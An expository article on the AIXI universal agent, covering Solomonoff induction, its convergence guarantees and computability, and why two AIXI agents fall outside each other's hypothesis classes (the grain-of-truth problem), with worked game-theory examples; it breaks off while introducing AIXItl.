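# AIXI and the problem of reasoning about other AIXI agents

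## What AIXI is and what its guarantees assume

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent that starts out ignorant of its world. The agent considers every hypothesis about that world that a computer program can express, gives more weight to shorter programs, and drops the programs that its experience contradicts. In each round, it takes the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and developed the theory in the book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's weighted average of hypotheses.

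Nobody can run AIXI, because its definition requires unlimited computation. Hutter proposed it as a standard for practical programs to aim at, much as exhaustive search of the game tree is for chess programs. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is the modern textbook on the theory. It teaches the prerequisites more gently than Hutter's 2005 book and adds results from the following twenty years, including work on several learning agents in one world. The proofs that AIXI learns assume that one of its hypotheses correctly describes its world, and this assumption fails when that world contains another AIXI.

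### Actions, percepts and value

In each round $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$. A percept consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy gives the probability of each action given the history, and an environment gives the probability of each next percept given the history and the latest action.

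In Hutter's setting, what happens next may depend on the whole history, so the complete history is the state and no state ever recurs. Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error) assumes instead that the latest percept and action determine what can happen next, so the agent can visit the same state many times and learn from the repetitions.

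A reward may count for less the later it comes. A discount function assigns each round $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$, and these weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a history $h$ is the expected discounted reward from then on, divided by the discount that remains:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k .$$

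The division keeps values between 0 and 1. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, an agent that receives reward 1 in every round has value 1, and an agent that receives 1 now and nothing afterwards has value 0.1. A finite lifetime of $m$ rounds is the special case where $\gamma_k$ is 1 up to round $m$ and 0 afterwards.

An agent that knows its environment can find the best policy by planning alone. It works out every possible future, averaging over percepts and maximizing over actions. Hutter regards this as ordinary decision theory. His contribution concerns an agent that does not know its environment, and it draws on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

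### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's problem has no actions in it. A predictor sees a sequence of bits and must give a probability for the next one.

Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. The chance that the coin flips spell out a particular program $p$ is $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program in bits. A 10-bit program therefore has probability 1/1024, and each further bit halves the figure. The probability that the output of $U$ begins with the string $x$ is the sum over the programs that print $x$ first, whatever they print later:

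$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)} .$$

(The sum counts only minimal programs, so a program isn't counted again with unused bits added to its end.) This $M$ is Solomonoff's prior. The predicted probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$. This division is Bayesian updating, because programs whose output disagrees with $x$ add nothing to either number, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

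The programs in this sum are deterministic, but the theory also covers random sources. Up to a constant factor, $M$ equals an average of probabilistic hypotheses $\nu$, each with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$. Such an average over a hypothesis class is a mixture. It follows at once that no hypothesis can outdo the mixture by more than a fixed factor:

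$$M(x)\;\ge\; c\cdot 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)\quad\text{for every string } x ,$$

where $c$ depends only on the choice of $U$. A mixture with this property dominates $\nu$. The inequality holds for strings of any length, and every guarantee below rests on it.

The probabilities in $M$ do not add up to one, because some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing anything more. Suppose three programs are still consistent with the data, with lengths of 2, 3 and 3 bits. The 2-bit program prints 0 next, one 3-bit program prints 1, and the other prints nothing more. The weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the predictor gives probability 1/2 to 0 and 1/4 to 1. The remaining 1/4 goes to no outcome. An assignment that can lose probability this way is called a semimeasure, and it is a measure if it never loses any. Removing the programs that print nothing more would not work, because no procedure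 can tell in general whether a program will print again.

### The AIXI formula

Hutter turned the predictor into an agent in two moves. He let the programs read the agent's actions as input, so that each program $q$ describes a world that responds to what the agent does. He then put the resulting mixture where planning requires the true environment. In the notation of the 2005 book, an agent with a lifetime of $m$ rounds chooses in round $k$

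$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_m\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)} .$$

It is easiest to read from the right:

- The last sum runs over all programs $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, produce exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The percepts up to round $k-1$ have already happened, so a program that gets any of them wrong drops out. All of AIXI's learning takes place here.
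- The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is the prior probability of the program.
- The bracket is the reward that the agent would collect from now to the end of its life along one possible future.
- The alternating sums and maxima carry out the planning. Each sum averages over what the agent may perceive next, and each maximum picks the best action in reply. They alternate because the agent will have seen the percept of round $k$ before it chooses its action in round $k+1$.

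The formula does not divide by the total weight of the surviving programs. That total is the same for every action, so dividing by it would not change which action ranks highest.

Hutter showed in 2000 that the sum over deterministic programs agrees, up to a constant factor, with a mixture ξ over all lower semicomputable environments (those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below). AIXI is thus the Bayes-optimal policy for ξ, meaning that it maximises expected reward under that mixture. Apart from the lifetime or discount, the only free choice is the universal machine $U$, which fixes the length of every program and therefore the prior. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike showed that an unlucky or malicious choice of prior can make the agent misbehave drastically.

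### A two-round example

A toy version has two actions, "left" and "right", a lifetime of two rounds and three hypotheses:

- Always-left, 2 bits long: "left" pays 1 in both rounds and "right" pays nothing.
- Always-right, 3 bits long: "right" pays 1 in both rounds and "left" pays nothing.
- Switch, 3 bits long: "left" pays 1 in round one and "right" pays 1 in round two, and the other action pays nothing.

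The raw weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Dividing by their total of 1/2 gives prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The agent then considers everything that could happen.

| First action | Reward | Probability | Posterior: Always-left / Always-right / Switch | Best second action | Expected reward in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 / 0 / 1/3 | left | 2/3 |
| left | 0 | 1/4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | right | 1 |
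| right | 1 | 1/4 | 0 / 1 / 0 | right | 1 |
| right | 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 / 0 / 1/3 | left | 2/3 |

Going left first has an expected value of 3/4 × (1 + 2/3) + 1/4 × (0 + 1) = 1.5. Going right first has an expected value of 1/4 × (1 + 1) + 3/4 × (0 + 2/3) = 1.0, so the agent goes left.

Whichever action the agent takes first, it learns whether Always-right is true, but nothing that distinguishes Always-left from Switch. The expected reward in round two is 0.75 either way, so the 0.5 difference in expected total reward comes entirely from round one. If Switch is true, the agent gets 1 in round one, plays "left" again because Always-left started with twice the weight, and gets 0 in round two. An agent that plays well according to its prior can therefore still miss reward that an agent who knew the true environment would have won.

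Suppose the agent is in a world outside its list, where "right" earns the reward in round one and "left" earns it in round two. The agent plays "left" and receives 0. Only Always-right fits this result, so its probability rises to 1, and the agent plays "right" and receives 0 again. All three hypotheses are now ruled out, and applying Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. AIXI's class is far larger than this one, but neither has any guarantee about worlds outside it.

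### Two guarantees and the condition they share

Solomonoff's theorem bounds the total error of his predictor over an infinite future. Let $\mu$ be the true source of the bits. Then, as Hutter states the result,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(x_k\mid x_{<k})-\mu(x_k\mid x_{<k})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+\text{constant}.$$

The constant in front of $K(\mu)$ is easy to check. By dominance, $\mu(x)/M(x)$ is at most $2^{K(\mu)}$, up to the fixed factor $c$, so its natural logarithm is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. This logarithm is a sum of one term per round, and the expectation of each term is at least twice the expected squared gap between the two predictions. Twice the total expected squared gap is therefore at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant, and halving gives the bound.

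For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is 100 × 0.3466, or about 34.7, plus the machine-dependent constant. Ignoring that constant, the predictor's probability for the actual next bit will be off by 0.5 or more in at most 139 rounds on average, since each such round adds at least 0.5², or 0.25, to the total. Because the total is finite over infinitely many rounds, the error must also tend to zero, and Hutter concludes that the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

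The expected number of wrong guesses is also bounded. If the best predictor that knows $\mu$ is expected to make $E$ errors, Solomonoff's predictor is expected to make at most $H+\sqrt{4EH+H^2}$ more, where $H$ is about $K(\mu)\ln 2$. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits and $E$ is 10,000, the bound is about 1,740 extra errors. For large $E$, the bound grows only with the square root of $E$, so the extra errors become a smaller share of the total as errors accumulate over a longer sequence.

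Hutter extended the squared-error bound to environments that react to actions, with almost the same proof. The bound ensures accurate predictions of the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes.

The other guarantee concerns value. Write $\pi$ for AIXI's policy and $h_{<t}$ for the history that $\pi$ produces in the true environment $\mu$. On-policy value convergence states that

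$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty ,$$

with probability 1. In the long run the agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do is correct. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, take this theorem from the 2005 book and use it in a proof described below.

Both theorems require the hypothesis class to contain the true environment $\mu$. The derivation above starts from dominance, which requires $\mu$ to have positive prior weight. Leike calls this setting "realizable", meaning that the data come from an unknown source in a known, countable class of candidates. The condition looks mild for a single agent in a computable world, because AIXI's class contains every computable environment and many others. Leike and Hutter describe the assumption that it contains the true environment as rather weak.

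On-policy convergence is much weaker than optimal action. An example from Hutter's 2000 paper shows this with two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. One action leads to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, and the other leads to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The environments differ only in which action leads where, so any fixed first action leads to hell in one of them. An agent in hell soon correctly predicts rewards of 0 forever, so its estimate of its own value converges to the true value, which is the lowest possible.

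A second example from the same paper concerns the speed of learning. Only one of a very large number $N$ of possible actions gives a reward, and describing that action takes about as many bits as describing the whole environment. No agent can do better than try the actions in some order, so for some environment in the class it will fail $N-1$ times before it succeeds. With a 100-bit description, $N$ is around $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$. The prediction bound for the same environment is still only about 34.7, because "this attempt will probably fail" is an accurate forecast nearly every time. A useful bound on lost reward therefore cannot depend on $K(\mu)$ alone, the way the prediction bound does.

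This is because choosing well requires correct beliefs about actions the agent does not take, and neither guarantee covers those beliefs. An agent with a poor opinion of an untried action may never collect the evidence that would change it, so Bayes-optimal agents may explore too little. Hutter saw this gap in 2000 and proposed counting wrong decisions instead of lost reward. He claimed without proof that AIXI's share of wrong decisions would tend to zero in every environment "of relevance". Later results weakened the hope of a general optimality theorem. One candidate standard was Pareto optimality, which a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike found that every policy meets this standard in the class of all computable environments, so it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

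### Levels of computability

How far AIXI lies out of reach of real computers matters for everything that follows, because its hypothesis class has a limit of the same kind. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give convenient definitions. For a quantity such as a probability or a value:

- It is computable if a program can approximate it to any precision one asks for. (Wyeth and colleagues use the word "estimable" here and keep "computable" for exact answers.)
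- It is lower semicomputable if a program can produce estimates that only ever rise and that approach the true value. At no stage does anyone know how far there is still to go.
- It is limit-computable if a program can produce estimates that eventually converge, possibly after moving up and down many times. Again nobody knows when they are close.

The number that is 1 if a given program halts and 0 if it does not is lower semicomputable. A procedure can start with the estimate 0, run the program, and change the estimate to 1 if the program halts. No single procedure computes this number for all programs. An ordinary program's successive estimates can converge only to limit-computable quantities. Approximating anything beyond these requires an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program halts. Whether a given program will go on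 printing forever is not limit-computable, so approximating the answer requires an oracle.

Solomonoff's prior $M$ and the mixture ξ are lower semicomputable, so ξ is itself a member of AIXI's hypothesis class. But Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI's policy is not computable for any choice of universal machine.

AIXI's policy is not computable. Suppose it were. Then a program could implement an environment that gives reward 0 for as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and reward 1 in every round from the first departure onwards. This environment is computable, so it has some prior weight $w>0$. AIXI never departs from its own policy, so in this environment it receives 0 forever, and by on-policy convergence the value it expects must fall below $w$ at some point. But the environment assigns probability 1 to every percept so far, so its posterior weight is still at least $w$, and departing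 in it is worth 1. The mixture value of departing is therefore at least $w$, which is more than AIXI expects from its own policy and contradicts that policy's optimality.

Hutter had earlier classified AIXI's actions as limit computable in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and the overview *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012). Leike and Hutter corrected this and identified two obstacles.

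When two actions have exactly equal value, a program that keeps refining its estimates may switch between them forever and never settle on an answer. Requiring only an ε-optimal policy, one whose value is always within ε of the best possible, removes this problem, because it is then enough to compare the values on a grid of spacing ε/2.

The other obstacle is the 2005 book's definition of value over an infinite horizon, which counts only futures in which the environment produces percepts forever. Leike and Hutter give an example with two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and the other gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent using the 2005 definition chooses the tiny reward, because the definition ignores the larger reward in the future that ends. Evaluating a policy under this definition requires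 knowing which programs produce percepts forever, which is not limit-computable. Defining value recursively, round by round, fixes this by counting each reward as soon as it arrives. Since rewards are never negative, the total then never decreases as the horizon lengthens, and the value becomes limit-computable.

| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | at most one level above limit-computable | limit-computable |
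| Infinite horizon, value as defined in 2005 | at most two levels above; for some universal machines, not limit-computable | at most one level above; for some universal machines, not limit-computable |
| Infinite horizon, recursive value | at most one level above | limit-computable |

The common claim that AIXI is not limit-computable is therefore true of the 2005 definition with an infinite horizon, and the proof uses specially constructed universal machines. Leike and Hutter prove that the exact policies in the other two rows are not computable, but leave open whether they are limit-computable. Their positive result is more useful here. With recursive value, for any chosen ε, some program converges to a policy that performs within ε of AIXI, and ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate.

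An ε-optimal policy is computable if the agent knows its environment and the environment never stops producing percepts. Most of the difficulty thus comes from not knowing the environment and from having to allow for programs that stop producing percepts.

### Best responses and two games

A game takes the actions of several agents in each round and gives the probabilities of the percepts each agent receives. For each agent, the game and the other agents' policies together form a single environment, called its subjective environment. The single-agent definitions of policy and value therefore apply to games unchanged.

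A best response is a policy that maximises an agent's value in its subjective environment, where the other agents follow their actual policies. If every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies, together they form a Nash equilibrium. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each agent's value is within ε of the highest it could reach if the others kept the same policies. When ε is 0, this is an exact Nash equilibrium.

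In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails at the same time. Agent 1 wins if the coins match and agent 2 wins if they differ. The winner receives 1 and the loser 0. Each cell gives agent 1's reward, then agent 2's.

| Matching pennies | Agent 2: heads | Agent 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1: tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the loser always does better by switching. In the only equilibrium of a single round, both agents choose heads or tails with equal probability. Any policy has an expected reward of 1/2 against such an opponent, so each agent is indifferent between heads and tails, but they are in equilibrium only if both mix them evenly. If agent 1 shows heads 60 per cent of the time while agent 2 stays at 50, agent 2 could raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.6 by always showing tails, and agent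 1 could gain nothing by changing. These two policies therefore form an ε-Nash equilibrium for any ε of 0.1 or more.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent either cooperates or defects. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives 0.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Agent 2: cooperate | Agent 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
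| **Agent 1: defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defection is the best response to either move because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. Dividing all the payoffs by 5 fits the convention that rewards lie between 0 and 1. This kind of rescaling does not change the optimal policies, provided the environment loses no probability to silent programs.

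Repeating the game adds equilibria, because an agent's later actions can depend on the other's earlier ones. Suppose both agents cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Continued cooperation has a weighted average value of 3. An agent that defects now gets 5 once and 1 from then on, for a weighted average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. Neither agent gains by defecting, so permanent cooperation is an equilibrium, as it is for any discount factor of 1/2 or more. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

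## Why AIXI has no hypothesis for another AIXI, and how much that matters

Suppose two AIXIs, A and B, play repeated matching pennies. A's subjective environment consists of the rules of the game and B's policy, so A needs a hypothesis that generates B's moves. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable opponent, but B is not computable.

### The missing hypothesis

The proof that AIXI's policy is not computable also works for this game. If a program could compute B's next coin from the rounds already played, a second program could use those predictions to beat B in every round, and switch to showing heads forever if B ever deviated from them. This second program would be computable, so it would be in B's hypothesis class. B would lose to it forever, even though deviating once would let B win from then on, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

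No program can therefore compute B's coins against every opponent. AIXI's class also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, but B is not one of them. B always shows a coin, so the probabilities of heads and tails add up to 1. A program that approximated both from below could also bound each from above, because neither can exceed 1 minus the current estimate of the other. It could then compute B's coins against every opponent, which is impossible.

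A's mixture thus gives no weight to the environment A is in. The error bound and on-policy convergence both depend on dominance, which requires a positive weight, so neither theorem applies to A. The same holds for B.

Matching pennies also shows what can go wrong with the predictions themselves. Take simplified AIXIs that know the rules and care only about the current round. Each is deterministic, given a fixed rule for ties. If both predicted the other's coin correctly, both would choose the winning reply and both would win, which the rules do not allow. Somebody loses every round, and the loser must have given the coin that appeared a probability of at most 1/2, or it would have chosen differently. The true probability of that coin was 1, so the loser's squared error in that round is at least 0.25. Over 1,000 rounds the two agents' errors add up to at least 250, and they keep growing.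 For a computable source with a 100-bit description, Solomonoff's theorem caps one predictor's expected total at about 34.7 plus a constant, however long the game lasts. At least one of these two agents has an infinite total. (A far-sighted agent might lose a round on purpose to influence later ones, so the argument does not carry over to full AIXI without more work.)

### Two programs that simulate each other

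Ordinary programs have a similar problem. Suppose each agent has the other's source code and tries to predict the other by running it. Agent 1 starts a simulation of agent 2, which starts a simulation of agent 1, and so on, so neither ever shows a coin. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* in which Vizzini tries to guess which cup holds the poison by reasoning about what his opponent expects him to think.

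Limiting the depth of simulation makes the programs halt, but their predictions can still be wrong. Suppose an agent at level 0 always shows heads, and an agent at each higher level chooses the best reply to what the other agent would do one level down.

| Level of both agents | Agent 1 (wins if the coins match) | Agent 2 (wins if they differ) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads | agent 1 |
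| 1 | heads | tails | agent 2 |
| 2 | tails | tails | agent 1 |
| 3 | tails | heads | agent 2 |
| 4 | heads | heads | agent 1 |

The pattern repeats every four levels, so simulating more levels never converges on an answer. An agent exactly one level above its opponent always wins, because it has simulated the opponent it faces. Two agents at the same level have each simulated a shallower opponent than the one they face.

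### Why a halting oracle only moves the problem up a level

AIXI lacks the computing power to predict its twin, but giving it more does not solve the problem, as *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains. A halting oracle would let a predictor compute the next bit under every hypothesis without getting stuck on those that run forever. But a halting oracle only answers questions about machines that have no halting oracle. The improved agent and its twin both have one, so the twin is again outside the agent's hypothesis class.

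Adding machines with halting oracles to AIXI's hypothesis class would include another AIXI, but an agent using this larger class needs a stronger oracle to determine which of those machines halt. A copy of the new agent also needs the stronger oracle, so it falls outside the larger class. Extending the class again leads to the same problem, because the agent must always be more powerful than the environments it considers.

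A single oracle cannot close the gap by always giving definite, correct answers about machines that use it, because a program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will halt and then do the opposite. Fallenstein and colleagues also consider a weaker oracle, which reports the bit that a program outputs and may give any answer if the program outputs nothing. This oracle fails too, because a program can ask for its own output and then output the opposite bit. Such a program always produces an output, so the oracle must answer correctly, yet both possible answers are wrong. The next section describes the solution, which is to let the oracle answer at random in such cases.

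### The grain of truth problem

This difficulty also arises in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied agents that know the repeated game they are playing but don't know each other's policies. Each agent has a prior over the others' policies, updates it during play, and acts optimally given its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such agents eventually play approximately as in an equilibrium if each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the others' actual policies.

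The other agents are also Bayesian, so they follow Bayes-optimal policies for their own priors. For a prior to meet the condition, the class of policies it covers must therefore contain the Bayes-optimal policies for agents with priors over that same class. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class with this property.

Wyeth and colleagues point out that two simple choices of policy class are of little use. The first is to pick an equilibrium and let each agent's class contain only the other agents' equilibrium policies. The agents' beliefs are then correct and their policies are best responses, but they have nothing to learn. The second is the class of all policies, which contains every best response but is uncountable. A prior can give positive weight to only countably many policies, because at most ten can have weight 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have weight 1/100 or more,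 and so on. Most policies would therefore have weight zero, perhaps including the ones the agents use.

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, observed that one AIXI is not a computable environment for another. He suspected that for most classes of environments, and possibly all, an environment containing the Bayes-optimal agent for the class falls outside the class. He asked whether any interesting class is an exception, whether two AIXIs would nevertheless converge to optimal play in a zero-sum game, and whether AIXIs perform well among other agents generally. He ranked this problem as the most important of his open questions and wrote that a satisfactory solution should earn a Nobel prize or a Turing award.

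The early results were mostly negative. John Nachbar, and separately Dean Foster and Peyton Young, proved that certain attractive properties cannot all hold at once. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) used reflective oracles, introduced in 2015, to build the first large class. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later wrote that the 2016 paper had focused on agents that do not know the game, and had not fully correctly stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Their own paper provides such a solution.

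### A small class that works

Before 2015 the known classes were small. The standard example is from Kalai and Lehrer, in which two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The class contains one policy for each round $t$, which cooperates until round $t$ or until the other agent defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. It also contains the policy that never defects first.

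The class contains its own best responses. Once either agent has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect. Before that, the agent only has to decide when to defect first, if at all. So whatever its prior, its best plan is to cooperate until some round, or for as long as the other agent does, and either plan is a policy in the class.

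The prior determines which round. Use the payoffs from before (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 if only one defects), and let each round count 0.9 times as much as the one before. Suppose the agent is certain that the other will cooperate now, and believes that it will defect in the next round with probability $h$. Defecting now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round:

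$$5+0.9+0.81+\dots=5+9=14 .$$

Waiting one round earns 3 now. In the next round the agent defects and gets 5 if the other still cooperates or 1 if it defects too, which is $5-4h$ on average. After that it gets 1 per round:

$$3+0.9\,(5-4h)+8.1=15.6-3.6h .$$

Defecting now is better than defecting next round once $h$ exceeds 4/9. (These are discounted totals, ten times the weighted averages in the earlier example of this game.)

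The agent could also wait longer before defecting, in which case its beliefs about later rounds matter too. Suppose it thinks that an opponent who cooperates next round will keep cooperating for as long as the agent does. Cooperating until the opponent defects is then worth $30-18.9h$, and the agent should defect now only if $h$ is above about 0.85. Leike and colleagues describe the Bayes-optimal policy as defecting when its belief that the other is about to defect passes a constant threshold, but the calculation shows that this threshold also depends on what the agent expects in later rounds. The class keeps its grain of truth with either threshold, because the threshold only changes the round in which the agent first defects.

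If both agents are Bayes-optimal, they either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. Both outcomes are equilibria of the repeated game.

### Why tit-for-tat breaks the class

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous action. Leike and colleagues note that adding it to the class destroys the grain of truth, because the Bayes-optimal policy no longer belongs to the class. With tit-for-tat, defection is no longer permanent, so an agent can gain by defecting and then cooperating again.

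Suppose an agent gives probability 1/5 to tit-for-tat and nearly all of the remaining 4/5 to the policy that cooperates in round one and defects from round two. (The other policies share a weight too small to affect the ranking below.) It can compare three plans:

| Plan | Total against tit-for-tat | Total against defection from round two | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect from the start | 14 | 14 | 14 |
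| Cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever | 30 | 11.1 | 14.88 |
| Defect once, cooperate in rounds two and three, then continue only if the other cooperated in round three | 29.3 | 12.29 | 15.69 |

Unlike the first two plans, the third is outside the class. It earns 5 in round one, when both possible opponents cooperate. In round two both defect, so the agent gets 0 and learns nothing. In round three tit-for-tat cooperates again and the other policy does not, so the agent knows which one it faces. No policy in the enlarged class, including tit-for-tat itself, earns more than 14.88 here. A policy from the original class never cooperates again after it has defected, and tit-for-tat never defects first.

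An agent with these beliefs therefore acts in a way that its opponent, which uses the same class, has ruled out. Adding the third plan to the class would add a possible opponent and so change the agent's beliefs, and the best response to the new beliefs might again fall outside the class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. AIXI's class is much larger but has the same defect.

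### How two AIXIs would actually play

The arguments so far prove that AIXI's guarantees do not cover a game against another AIXI, but not that two AIXIs must play badly.

A predictor can do well even if its class doesn't contain the true environment, provided some hypothesis in the class is close enough. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) proves an error bound for this case. Let $\rho$ be any hypothesis in the class, with prior weight $w_\rho$. The expected total squared error is at most $-\ln w_\rho$ plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true environment and $\rho$, which measures how far apart their probabilities are. If the divergence stays finite, the predictions still converge.

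Suppose two AIXIs, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma and both defect in every round from some point on. B's policy as a whole is not computable, but the actions that A sees are, because a short program can list the early rounds and then print "defect" forever. Under A's actual actions, this program gives the same percepts as B, so the second term in the bound is zero and A's predictions become accurate. Both agents would then correctly predict what they see but might still be wrong about how the other would respond to cooperation. The simplified AIXIs in matching pennies can't settle into a computable sequence of coins. If they did, both would eventually predict it and try to win the same round, which only one of them can do.

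An agent can fail to predict its opponent forever and still lose little reward. In matching pennies, two agents that each win half the rounds get the same average reward as in equilibrium, however poor their predictions. The argument above shows that at least one agent's predictions keep failing, but not how often each agent wins.

*Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) reports simulations that come closest to testing this. They use a small Bayesian agent modeled on AIXI, and in most runs the agent plans eight rounds ahead. Each of its hypotheses is an opponent whose next action depends, with unknown probabilities, only on what both agents did in the previous round. To estimate these probabilities, the agent counts how often the opponent has taken each action in a given situation and adds one to each count. If the opponent has cooperated 3 times out of 4 in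 some situation, the agent gives cooperation a probability of (3+1)/(4+2), or 2/3, the next time. The agent's own actions therefore depend on counts over the entire history, and none of its hypotheses describes an opponent like that. Since the agent has no hypothesis for a copy of itself, the experiment reproduces AIXI's problem on a small scale.

The results varied from game to game:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents chose the same action in every round and did not learn properly. Poland and Hutter tried to fix this by giving one agent a different planning depth, but then neither agent learned to cooperate. The same agent quickly learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat, which is in its class.
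- In matching pennies, the agent that wanted the coins to match won every round. Once Poland and Hutter broke the symmetry, both agents learned to alternate.
- In the battle of the sexes, a game where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places, the agents learned to take turns. That is the best arrangement for the couple as a whole.

The effect of a missing hypothesis therefore varied. The failure to cooperate is also weak evidence of bad play in the relevant sense, because mutual defection is an equilibrium and each agent may have been responding well to the other. The simulations also don't show what AIXI itself would do. Its hypothesis class contains every pattern a program can express, so it could discover regularities in a copy's behaviour that these agents could not represent. Later theorems about equilibrium play concern modified agents with reflective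 oracles, so they don't resolve Hutter's question about two ordinary AIXIs either.

### The case for leaving AIXI unchanged

One can accept all of this and still see no reason to change AIXI. Hutter offered it as a standard for practical programs to aim at, and Veness and colleagues likewise describe it as a definition of optimal behaviour given unlimited computation, meant to guide the design of algorithms. Such a standard describes what one agent should do in an unknown world, and it is not wrong just because AIXI has no hypothesis for another AIXI.

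The class is also less restrictive than it first appears. Any opponent that someone could build would run on a computer, and AIXI's class includes every computable policy, including any practical approximation of AIXI. The missing opponent is another uncomputable agent, which no one can build. On this view, the grain of truth problem arises from assuming that two such agents exist and interact.

Veness and colleagues gave the standard some practical support with the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Their agent replaces AIXI's two infeasible parts. It uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of summing over all possible futures, sampling futures from its model and taking more samples for actions that have looked promising so far. It also mixes over prediction suffix trees instead of all programs. These trees predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. The context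 tree weighting algorithm computes this mixture exactly and quickly, giving simpler trees more prior weight.

They tested the agent on mazes, a version of Pac-Man and several small games. One was Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck and two actions, pass and bet, but still rewards bluffing. The agent acted second against an opponent that followed a fixed equilibrium policy, and could win at most 1/18 of a chip per round on average, or about 0.056. After five million rounds it averaged 0.06, which matched the optimum to two decimal places, and it needed about a tenth of a second per decision. On the test problems it did at least as well as the two rival learning programs the researchers ran.

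The poker opponent did not learn, so the experiment tested how well the agent adapts to a fixed policy. A second copy of the agent would have chosen actions that depended on everything since the first round, while the trees in the poker test used only the last 42 bits. Veness and colleagues name this restricted class of models as one of two main limitations. The other is that full Bayesian planning over a realistic horizon still took too much computation, so the agent had to use a rule of thumb to help it explore.

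They also reported early experiments in which the agent learned to predict the actions its own search would choose, and used those predictions to make its simulated futures more realistic. This improved its performance in a maze. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed in 2023, goes much further and replaces planning with predictions of its own later actions. Wyeth and colleagues see it as an extreme case of a common reinforcement learning method in which a program learns to imitate the results of its own search and so needs to search less.

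### What happens when the agent is bounded too

The defence relies on AIXI having unlimited computing power and its real opponents having only limited power. A practical agent lacks this advantage. Hutter's 2005 book defines a bounded version, AIXI*tl*, whose candidate policies are programs of up to $l$ bits. In each round, it runs each program for at most $t$ steps and takes its action from the one with the highest provable value.

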